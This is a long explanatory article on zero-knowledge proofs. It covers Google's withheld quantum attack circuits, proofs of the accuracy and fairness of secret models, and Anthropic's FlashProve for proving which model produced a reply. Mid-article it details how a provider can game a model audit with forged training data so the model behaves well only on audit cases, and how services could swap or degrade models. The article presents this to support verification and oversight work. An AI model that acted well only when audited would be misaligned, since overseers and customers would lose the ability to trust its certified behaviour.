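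The key idea was already public. A circuit can compute a modular inverse with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly reduces a pair of numbers. Earlier designs built up the answer during the reduction, and the extra numbers this required took a lot of space. The new method first reduces the pair and records only the decisions made at each step, such as whether to swap the numbers or subtract one from the other. It then replays these decisions on other numbers to get the answer. For example, to invert 5 modulo 13, the circuit starts with the pair (13, 5). It swaps the numbers to get (5, 13), subtracts 5 from 13 to get (5, 8) and halves the 8 to get (5, 4), so it records "swap" and "subtract" for that step.

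Google researchers had described this technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm about four months before they announced their proofs. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover this by reading its earlier papers, and didn't expect the secret to last the year.

Schrottenloher's work gave the public a second reason to believe Google's figures that doesn't depend on SP1 or on Google's software. Ivezic (2026), who runs a consultancy on quantum risk, argues in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams can now rely on the numbers with confidence. That is fair for the approximate resources an addition needs, but the evidence has limits. Schrottenloher puts the circuit's failure rate at about one in 10,000 or less, based on 10,000 successful random tests. A circuit with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass that many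 tests 37% of the time, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. To save time, his simulation also used ordinary arithmetic for some exact parts of the circuit instead of simulating every gate.

The ECDSA.Fail contest, which began on 30 May, soon went further:

| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
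| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest circuit adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |
| Later contest circuit with some errors repaired | 1,419 | 1.4 million |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the designers counted resources and tested correctness in different ways. The adapted contest circuit failed on 0.191% of 100,000 independent inputs. Long and colleagues found no failures when they tested the repaired circuit on another 100,000 inputs, but they know of specific inputs on which it fails.

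More than 100 people took part in the contest's first eight weeks, many with AI agents that could search the literature and test ideas for hours. But no agent found the key idea in Google's earlier paper. Contestants began to use the idea only after Schrottenloher had shown how to apply it to point addition, then quickly improved on it. Long and colleagues caution that Schrottenloher's paper appeared only days after the contest started, when few people had joined and their agents' search tools were still basic. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how long such a secret would stay hidden from a determined search by AI.

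### Whether to publish

Gidney now thinks Google should have published the circuits openly, and gives three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to share such research. First, announcing a secret attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could increase the number working on a particular problem a hundredfold. Second, knowing that a solution exists helps people find one. He mentions the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Competitors also learned from Google's proofs how many qubits and gates to aim for. Third, publishing a proof reveals who knows the secret, and a criminal or a government could threaten them to get it. Gidney thinks this last risk would make such a proof foolish if quantum computers capable of the attack already existed.

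Open publication would also have let other researchers check and improve the circuits immediately. Symbolic Software worried that if such proofs became normal, outsiders could verify only the claims the prover chose, and that groups less trustworthy than Google might exploit this.

The case for withholding is that a complete design helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders mainly need to know how large a quantum computer would have to be, and they could learn that from the proof. The contest is some evidence for this view, because its participants made rapid progress once they could build on Schrottenloher's design. Google's announcement also prompted Symbolic Software's advice to its clients two months before anyone else had published comparable circuits, although an open paper would presumably have prompted the same advice.

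Secrecy is most useful if it lasts until defenders have fixed the problem. Google aims to finish moving its own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in 2029, and others may take longer. Two months of secrecy was far too short to help them, and no quantum computer could have run the attack during that time. Withholding details makes more sense for a flaw that developers can fix within weeks, especially if the idea behind it hasn't been published. Trail of Bits argues that even then, a proof can't replace publishing the details after the fix, because defenders learn from them.

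### What a hash alone would have shown

Google could have taken a simpler approach and published only the SHA-256 hash of the circuit file. If Google later released the file, anyone could confirm that it had the circuit by 30 March. Researchers can use the same method to claim credit for a discovery, or to record when they found a software flaw, without revealing the details.

Until somebody releases the file, however, the hash proves nothing about what it contains. The file could describe a working quantum circuit, a broken one or something unrelated. A list of 100 hashes, each supposedly of a report on an undisclosed software flaw, doesn't show that there are 100 flaws or that any of them is serious. Somebody could also easily hash 100 different predictions about next year's best circuit and reveal only the one that came true.

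Publishing only a hash would have avoided most of the problems that Gidney describes, because a hash doesn't reveal that a solution exists, how good it is or even what it is about. For the same reason, it would have given the owners of vulnerable systems no warning.

Google's proofs also include hashes, so if Google ever releases the circuits, people can check that they are the ones it tested. The hashes changed between the first and second versions of the paper because Google began to hash the circuit files directly instead of the data that its software had read from them. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits stayed the same, but nobody outside Google can confirm this without seeing them. Google could have used the zkVM to prove that both hashes came from the same circuit.

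Researchers had proposed zero-knowledge proofs for software flaws before Google's announcement. According to Babbush and colleagues, that work had mostly demonstrated the idea on flaws that were already public. A researcher could prove, for example, that a secret input makes a program crash. Unlike a hash, this proof would show the program's developer that the flaw was real before the developer saw the input.

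## Accuracy and fairness certificates for a secret model

Google's program could generate the tests for its secret circuit itself, because a computer can correctly add any number of pairs of points on an elliptic curve. Most tests of an AI model need real cases with known answers, such as past insurance claims and the right decision on each. Somebody has to collect those cases, and a certificate of accuracy is weak evidence if the provider knew them before it finished the model.

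### Proving a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration of how a provider can prove a secret model's score on a public test. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider converts the model into an arithmetic circuit with ezkl, a toolkit that members of the team develop. This produces a large proving key and a small verification key.
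2. The provider runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and records every output.
3. For each test case, it proves that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) gives the output y for the input x. The weights W are the witness, and the hash serves as the commitment.
4. It combines the proofs into a certificate of the model's score.

The simplest certificate is a bundle of the individual proofs. The verifier checks each proof, confirms that they all have the same H(W), and compares the outputs with the correct answers. If 9,700 of 10,000 outputs match, the hidden model scored 97%.

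A bundle reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. To avoid this, the provider can publish only the final score, along with a proof that checks all the proofs in the bundle. But the individual outputs can be useful to the public. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. An outsider could calculate the accuracy for each group from the bundle, but not from the score alone.

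The models in the demonstration were small, and proving even one output could take a long time:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
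| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

These timings from 2024 are mostly out of date, and the newer system FlashProve gives a better idea of current proving times. The language model needed a separate proof for each token, and each proof took about 46 minutes. A test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken about 32 days on one machine, although the provider could have split the work among several.

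For very small models, the computing time is manageable. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, used ezkl on a credit-scoring network with 7,800 weights. Proving one score took 0.74 seconds on a desktop-class Apple processor, and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. Running the network without a proof took about 7 microseconds, so proving a score took roughly 100,000 times as long as computing it.

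Such a proof concerns a slightly different model, because the circuit works with rounded numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to one part in a thousand. This rarely matters for a score of 0.8 when the pass mark is 0.5, but it could reverse the decision for a score of 0.5003.

### Challenging the model in use

A provider could earn a good score with one model and then serve another. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They imagine a company that trains a model to be safer, which lowers its performance somewhat, publishes the safety results, and then gives its customers the original version.

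The remedy proposed by South and colleagues is to let a customer who has received an output challenge the provider to prove that the certified weights give that output for the customer's input. The provider can reply immediately and make the slow proof later, if someone asks for it. South and colleagues suggest that the customer could pay for the challenge and receive a reward if the provider fails it.

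The proof establishes only that the certified model would give the same reply, not that it produced the original one. That may be enough for an insurance customer. If the insurer secretly uses a harsher model, it can't prove the denial of any claim that the certified model would have approved. If the two models disagree on 5% of claims, challenging 100 randomly chosen claims would expose the insurer with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

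Without challenges or some other check on the running service, the certificate covers only the committed model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with hardware attestation or signed logs of the models a server loads.

### Proving that a model is fair

To certify fairness, the provider replaces the accuracy score with a fairness measure. Demographic parity, one of the simplest, compares how often a model gives a favourable decision to members of two groups. Let h be the model, S₀ and S₁ the test cases from each group, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of cases. The gap is

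Δ(h) = | (1/n₀) Σ_{x in S₀} 1[h(x) = 1] − (1/n₁) Σ_{x in S₁} 1[h(x) = 1] |,

where 1[h(x) = 1] is 1 if the model approves case x and 0 if it doesn't. If a lender's model approves 300 of 600 men and 180 of 400 women, the gap is |0.50 − 0.45| = 0.05. The certificate states that the gap is no larger than a public limit t, such as 0.1.

This gap does not measure whether the decisions are correct. A model that approved people by tossing a coin would have a gap near zero, so a fairness certificate usually needs an accuracy certificate as well.

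Confidential-PROFITT, a system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, certifies demographic parity for decision trees, which decide through a series of simple comparisons. As Luck and colleagues describe it, the provider trains the tree with an algorithm that limits unfairness and commits to the tree and the training data. The provider then proves that the training records' paths through the tree satisfy the fairness limits. The public sees neither the tree nor the records. However, the design relies on the provider, which chooses the records, to commit to them honestly.

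### From a clean test to a limit on risk

Suppose a provider proves that its model gave no harmful reply to any of 1,000 test prompts. The model may still fail on other prompts, but the result limits how often it is likely to do so. If it fails on a share ε of all prompts, its chance of passing 1,000 independent ones is (1 − ε)^1000. This chance is 5% when

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

A model with a failure rate above 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts, so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.47%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Even 0.3% may be too high for a popular service, because it would allow 3,000 harmful replies in every million.

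The bound holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. If all the test prompts were in English, but 2% of users' prompts were in other languages and the model failed on 40% of those, these failures alone would give it a failure rate of 0.8%. The bound also doesn't apply when someone searches for prompts that make the model fail.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove this limitation. It proves that the committed model gave certain replies and that the failure count is correct, but it doesn't cover how the prompts were chosen. A provider could try 100,000 prompts, keep 1,000 that went well and produce a valid proof of a clean result on those, even though the 0.3% figure would then be meaningless.

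The proof must also include the rule for deciding what counts as a failure. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. South and colleagues note that it is much harder for a programming test, where a fully private certificate would have to prove that the code the model wrote ran and gave the right result.

### A model that behaves well only in the audit

A provider that sees the test cases too early can defeat an audit even if the auditor chose them. South and colleagues warned that a provider could fit a bad model closely to a benchmark, serve that model honestly and pass every check. In a study at USENIX Security 2026, Luck and colleagues investigated how far a dishonest provider could exploit this and which published systems would allow it.

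In the weak version of an audit, the auditor sends the test cases to the provider, the provider commits to a model, and the two run a zero-knowledge proof of the model's score. The commitment prevents later changes to the model, but the provider has already seen the test by then. Luck and colleagues point out that this order is common. A company that audits another company's model typically discloses its test data, which often come from public benchmarks, and nothing ensures that the provider finished the model before seeing them.

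A provider can then design its training data so that a model trained on it in the normal way answers the audit cases correctly but follows a different rule elsewhere. Luck and colleagues proved that an insurer could get a perfect audit score with a decision tree that denies every claim that isn't nearly identical to one in the audit.

The insurer's deception in this example is in the data. The insurer doesn't forge a proof or switch models, and because its training procedure is sound, it could even add a valid proof that it trained the model correctly. Customers would still lose their claims even though every detail of the certificate was true.

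### How large the deception can be

Luck and colleagues tested the attack on six public datasets, including records on employment, credit and crime. For each dataset, they used up to 1,000 cases as the audit set and held out 30% of the data to test the model on fresh cases. They repeated each decision-tree experiment ten times.

In the most extreme result, a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit cases and less than 30% on fresh cases from the same source. In the fairness attack, on three datasets with sex as the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 afterwards. A gap of 1 means the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

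They also imitated the dishonest insurer, using employment records in place of claims. During the audit, the model denied about as many cases as an honest model would have, but on fresh cases it denied nearly everyone. Its accuracy there fell only to about 60%, because denial was correct for about that share of the records. A customer who looked only at accuracy might underestimate how badly the model behaved.

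The attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On the employment data, a network averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit cases and 69.8% on others. The gap is large, but the network would have failed an audit with a pass mark of 95%. Luck and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they used wide, shallow networks to encourage memorisation. The results don't show how well the attack would work on a large language model.

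Luck and colleagues say that the attacks remain effective when the provider knows only a small fraction of the audit cases. But the fewer cases the provider knows, the less it can overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers every case the provider knows and has accuracy a on the rest. To reach a pass mark t, the provider must know at least a fraction (t − a)/(1 − a) of the cases. With a pass mark of 95%, the provider must know roughly 93% of the cases if the model's true accuracy is 30%, and half of them if it is 90%.

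Luck and colleagues tried to detect forged training data by comparing it with the audit data, using Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values spread. Neither test detected the forgery. The provider can make the two datasets look alike by including extra copies of the audit cases in the forged data, and Luck and colleagues proved that it can always pass Welch's test this way. In their experiments, the forged data resembled the audit data more closely than honest data did, which might itself make an auditor suspicious. They think other statistical tests are unlikely to work, but leave the question open.

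### Which published systems are vulnerable

Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems for auditing models privately, including a method by Zhang and colleagues for decision trees and one by Kang and colleagues for neural networks. For each system, they asked whether a provider could pass the audit with a bad model by knowing the data in advance or controlling them.

| System | What it certifies | Resists the attack | Reason |
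|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | Depends on use | Allows a public test set |
| zkCNN | Accuracy | Depends on use | Allows a public test set |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | Depends on use | Allows a public test set |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Group fairness | No | Relies on the provider's training data |
| P2NIA | Group fairness | No | The provider supplies the test data |
| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy of training data | No | Relies on the provider's training data |
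| OATH | Group fairness | Yes | Can check customers' real queries |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | Yes | Certifies each decision separately |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy | Yes | The provider commits before seeing the test |

Six of the nine are therefore at least partly vulnerable. The first three in the table are vulnerable when used in a way that their designers allow. They don't specify when the provider should see the test data, so their safety depends on how carefully the auditor uses them.

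Luck and colleagues stress that they found no errors in the cryptography. The proofs are sound, and "this model scored 99% on these cases" is a true statement. The systems fail because readers want to know how the model will treat the next customer, which the proofs don't establish. Some of the designs also assume that the provider is honest at the point where an audit is supposed to do without trust. P2NIA doesn't use cryptography to link the provider's answers to its model, so the provider could invent the answers.

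The systems that resist the attack also have limits. The provider can cheat OATH's initial check if it supplies the data, but OATH later checks fairness on the queries that customers send. The later check requires that the provider, its customers and the auditor don't collude. FairProof gives each customer a certificate with a lower bound on a measure of individual fairness, meaning that similar people get similar decisions. It can't establish before deployment whether the model is fair.

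Kang and colleagues add payments to the protocol. The provider commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set. If the provider can't prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the client pays for the service. Luck and colleagues approve of this order but note that the method gives no formal guarantee for data outside the test set.

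### Commit first, then draw the test

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose changes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random from the population of interest and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the required score on these cases.

The provider can no longer fit the model to the test, because the model is already fixed. Three accuracy systems (zkCNN, ezDPS and the one by Zhang and colleagues) can supply the proof in the third step without major changes.

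Luck and colleagues also calculate what the result implies about cases outside the test. Suppose the auditor wants a model with an error rate of at most t, and accepts one whose error rate on n test cases is at most t + δ. The margin δ allows for chance variation in the test cases. A model whose true error rate is at most t then fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). The same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes.

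With a target of 5% errors, 10,000 test cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the model passes if it makes errors on at most 7% of the cases. Both probabilities are then below 0.1%. But a passing model might have a true error rate of up to 9%, so the certificate supports a claim of 91% accuracy, not 95%. To support 95%, the auditor would have to require 97% accuracy on the test. With only 1,000 cases, the same confidence requires a margin of about 6 points, and a 5% error target would support a claim of only about 83% accuracy.

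This formula gives a loose limit because it covers every possible error rate. The direct calculation for a clean test gives a much tighter one, which is why 1,000 prompts without a failure were enough for a bound of 0.3%. The repaired protocol can use that calculation too, since it works with any test whose chance of passing a bad model has a known limit. However, a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of passing a clean test of 1,000 prompts, even though its error rate is well within the 0.3% bound.

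Certifying fairness takes more data. For demographic parity, the model passes if the gap on the test is at most t + 2δ, and the auditor can then conclude the true gap is at most t + 4δ. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of cases in the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of the population, a random draw needs about 200,000 cases to include 10,000 of its members. But the auditor doesn't need to know the correct decision in each case, because demographic parity doesn't depend on it.

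The repair doesn't work for Confidential-DPproof, which certifies that a provider trained a model with protections for the privacy of the people in its data. The provider has to choose those data before training, so there is no fresh test to draw. Proofs about training need some other evidence of where the data came from.

### Who chooses the test, and when

With the repair in place, a certificate can support a statement such as "the model behind this commitment errs on at most 9% of cases like those the auditor drew". A customer can use challenges to check that the insurer's decisions match that model. The certificate doesn't support claims about other populations or about adversarial inputs. It covers a subgroup only if the auditor tests that subgroup separately with enough cases.

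The auditor, or another party independent of the provider, must choose the test data after the provider commits to its model. Choosing at random from a public benchmark doesn't help, because the provider could have fitted its model to the whole benchmark. In the insurance example, the company could commit to its model on 1 March, and the auditor could draw from claims that customers file in April, which the model can't have been trained on. The auditor would need to get the claims from a source the insurer can't filter, and wait until experts had settled the correct decision on each.

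A test set of this kind can be used for only one audit, because the provider normally sees the cases during the proof and could fit its next model to them. Luck and colleagues suggest three ways around this. The auditor can collect fresh data each time, which is slow and expensive. It can hide the cases during the audit with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result from their combined secrets without showing them to each other. Or it can monitor the model continuously on real customers' data. Trusted hardware would also keep the cases hidden, if the auditor trusts the chip.

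The auditor has to record every attempt, because a provider that shows only its favourable audits can eventually pass by luck. The guarantee also depends on the auditor being honest. If the auditor gives the provider the April claims before the provider commits to a model, the original attack becomes possible again, and no one could detect this from the finished proof.

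## FlashProve: proving which model produced a reply

A certificate of accuracy or fairness covers the model a provider committed to, but a different model may answer customers. The challenges that South and colleagues proposed would make the provider prove which model produced a reply, but in 2024 such proofs were far too slow for language models of useful size. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces these proofs for a model with 400 billion weights.

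The wording of a reply doesn't show which model wrote it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), a service might substitute a cheaper model to save money or a stronger one to inflate its results, and an attacker might tamper with the replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that a service could use the right model but save money by storing its weights less precisely, ignoring earlier parts of a conversation, or resending an old answer to a similar question. Evaluators and regulators can't confirm that the model a developer later serves is the one they tested or approved.

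FlashProve is for verifiers who want to check which model produced a reply but don't have the model's weights and don't want to trust a chip. Trusted hardware can link a reply to a model, but a stolen attestation key makes the link worthless. Rerunning the request and comparing the results requires the weights, which customers of a model such as Claude don't have. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

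### Fixing the weights and the arithmetic

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. FlashProve builds this commitment from a Merkle tree and a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy to data. The encodings of two different sets of weights differ in many places, so the verifier can detect a substitution by checking a few random positions. Random numbers mixed into the encoding keep the weights secret.

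The provider also has to define exactly what the model computes. GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

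A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, which can change the sum. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that such a difference can change which token gets the highest score, and that one changed token changes everything after it. There is then no single correct reply to prove, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only integers, which give the same sum in any order.

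The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, like the toy example of Schnorr's protocol. That example worked modulo 23, where 2 and 25 are the same number, so a dishonest prover could pass one off as the other. A proof system has to keep every intermediate result within a range where this can't happen. FlashProve uses a prime close to 2^64. Solberg's system, also called Sable, uses a smaller prime, near 2^31, to make proving faster, but it needs extra checks to keep the numbers in range.

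### Checking a matrix product at random points

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose A contains values computed from the user's text, B contains weights, and the prover claims that their product is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The simplest test is Freivalds' check, which compares the two sides after multiplying both by a random vector:

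1. The prover fixes all three matrices.
2. The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3).
3. It computes B·r = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38), and then A·(28, 38) = (104, 236).
4. It computes C·r = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236). The results match, so it accepts.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239 and the check would have failed. A wrong second row of (46, 48) would have passed with this r, because it also gives 236. But the prover has to fix C before it learns r, so it can't choose an error that it knows will pass. When the verifier picks r at random modulo a prime p, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. For a prime close to 2^64, that is about one in 18 billion billion.

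The check also takes much less computation than redoing the work. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes 75 million.

However, a verifier who uses Freivalds' check has to read the whole of B, which contains the secret weights. A method called sumcheck avoids this. It turns each matrix into a formula that gives the original entries at 0 and 1 and can also be evaluated elsewhere. For a 2×2 matrix M with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the formula is

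M(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·M₀₀ + (1−x)y·M₀₁ + x(1−y)·M₁₀ + xy·M₁₁.

If C is the product of A and B, then C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y) for every x and y, including values that don't correspond to any row or column. With the same matrices, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3. The prover opens C(2, 3) = 100 from its commitment.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k)·B(k, 3), which is 2k² + 18k + 40.
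3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks another random number, k = 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
5. The prover opens A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 from its commitments, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

The verifier has read one value from each matrix, and would still read only one from each if the matrices were larger. Doubling the shared dimension of A and B adds one round like steps 2 to 4.

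Even these single values leak information. The 16 is a weighted sum of the four weights in B, so four different sums like it would normally be enough to calculate all four weights. Solberg estimates that a large model's weights would leak after about 19,000 unprotected proofs. A zero-knowledge system adds random numbers to mask the values it opens.

Sumcheck is central to Sable and to two earlier systems, zkLLM and DeepProve. FlashProve uses interactive oracle proofs, a broader family of protocols in which the verifier reads a few random positions in long encoded messages from the prover. Sumcheck and interactive oracle proofs both rely on the principle that a false claim about a large calculation is very unlikely to pass a test at a random point.

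### Tables for the other steps

Between matrix products, a model applies functions that aren't built from additions and multiplications alone. One of them, SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. FlashProve handles such steps with tables. A toy table for SiLU, with the outputs multiplied by ten and rounded, would look like this:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
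|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −2 | −3 | 0 | 7 | 18 | 29 |

The prover then has to show that every pair of input and output it used appears in the table. Solberg does this in Sable with a method called LogUp. It first uses random numbers to combine each pair into a single number. If the pairs used become a₁, a₂ and so on, and the table's rows become t₁, t₂ and so on, the prover states how often it used each row (m₁, m₂, …) and shows that

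Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

at a random point X. An honest prover's terms match exactly. If the prover claimed that an input of 1 gives 9, the left side would have a term that no row on the right could supply, and the two sides would almost certainly differ.

The method fails if a prover repeats a false pair p times, because the false terms then sum to zero modulo p. Proving 16,384 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than Sable's prime p, which is about two billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into smaller groups and checks each group.

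The Fiat–Shamir transform again turns the exchange into a single file. The customer downloads FlashProve's 6.5 MB commitment once and a separate proof for each request. The verification software needs only the commitment, the proof, the prompt and the reply.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a third party's compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta, with four-bit weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its weights to process each token, about 16 billion out of 400 billion. The proof therefore takes much less computation. FlashProve works only for models of this type.

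On one H100, a common data-centre GPU, the prover processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB, and a CPU verified it in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one. Help Net Security reports that the prover needs about 290 GB of system memory because the weights don't fit on the GPU and must be loaded in pieces.

The speed depends on proving many requests together. Solberg notes that Anthropic used batches of 24, so a batch took about 220 seconds, or roughly 9 seconds per request. Proving a single request took 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name. The 110 tokens include the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one new token at the end of a 1,024-token window. Anthropic also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed.

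Anthropic compared FlashProve with ordinary serving by vLLM, a popular program for running language models, on eight H100s. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time per token overall, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Song and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, both make clear that the baseline is prompt processing. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate a reply one token at a time, which usually takes more GPU time per token. For a long reply, proving would therefore probably take a smaller multiple of the total serving time. Proving every reply from a large service would still take far too much GPU time.

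The provider also has to renew its commitment. Each commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers only 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests, presumably because each batch uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. One GPU would need almost five years to process that many requests, but a thousand would do it in two days. After each renewal, somebody would have to establish that the new commitment contains the same weights as the old one.

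### Progress since 2024

In 2024, zkLLM was one of the first systems to prove the output of a language model of useful size. It kept the weights secret and took 803 seconds to prove one inference by a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on an A100, an older GPU. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system based on sumcheck. An unofficial copy of the project's documentation, *deep prove*, describes the system as zero-knowledge and lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as models whose inference it can prove, from the input to the choice of the next token.

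| System | Model | Reported time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

These times come from different GPUs and cover different tasks, but the improvement is large. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. Per weight used in the calculation, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable is on Qwen2.5. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites a more direct comparison from Anthropic's report. A system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick, while FlashProve would take about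 nine seconds at its average speed.

Sable proves more about a reply than FlashProve. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, while FlashProve handles up to 1,024. Its proof covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and any random choices, which follow from a seed that the provider can't choose. With FlashProve, someone can cut the end off a reply and the rest will still verify as a shorter reply. But Sable's proofs are 106 to 477 MiB. They also aren't zero-knowledge, so Solberg intends them for models whose weights are already public.

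A company called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but hasn't released its code. It labels these figures alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

If the customer can read the model's weights, other methods need less computation. In *Maverick*, the customer's own computer checks the server's matrix products, and the server only has to run the model. This method can't replace FlashProve when the model is secret.

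### A proof about a slightly different model

Converting a model to integers changes its answers. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked a different next token first than the 16-bit model did at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, the two versions would produce the same 20-token reply about 24% of the time and the same 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time.

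Anthropic compared 192 stored replies from the floating-point model with the integer model's first choices, and none matched at every position. Ticong notes that the researchers only scored these replies and didn't run the full cryptographic verification. The result means that an honest provider serving Maverick in the usual way couldn't prove its replies under the strict rule. It doesn't suggest that anyone swapped the model.

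One solution is to loosen the rule so that the integer model doesn't have to rank every token in the reply first, but the looser the rule, the less the proof establishes. Suppose the rule accepts any of the model's three most likely tokens at each position. There are then 3^100 acceptable replies of 100 tokens, and a cheaper model could have written one of them. An attacker might also be able to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" where both are among the model's top three tokens. Ticong points out that a reply that passes such a test may not have come from the committed model.

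The other solution is to serve the integer model itself, so that the proof and the reply come from the same calculation. Solberg wrote software that does this for Sable's version of Qwen2.5. With one user at a time, it generated text slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit version of the model. With 32 users, it generated text at 79% of that version's speed and read long prompts 2.7 times slower.

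The integer model was also somewhat less accurate, scoring 81.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A standard 8-bit version scored 83.0%, so most of the loss comes from how Sable makes the arithmetic provable. The integer model was also worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and Solberg traces about a third of that loss to rounding in the attention calculation, which determines how strongly each token influences the others. Using more digits there would make proofs an estimated 30% to 68% slower.

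Random sampling is another difficulty, because FlashProve's strict rule requires the model to choose the most likely token every time. A service using FlashProve would have to change both its model's arithmetic and how the model chooses tokens.

### What a valid proof covers

By default, FlashProve proves only that the committed model would choose one particular token, given the text before it. That earlier text may include most of the reply, and the proof doesn't show who wrote it. An intermediary could delete "not" from a medical warning and still obtain a valid proof for a token three sentences later, because the altered warning would be part of the input. Customers therefore need to confirm that the proof checks every token they rely on.

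The verifier also needs the complete input. Commercial chatbots usually put the provider's instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. If the provider keeps these secret, the customer can't verify the reply. Song lists hidden prompts and hidden reasoning among the things FlashProve and similar systems don't handle.

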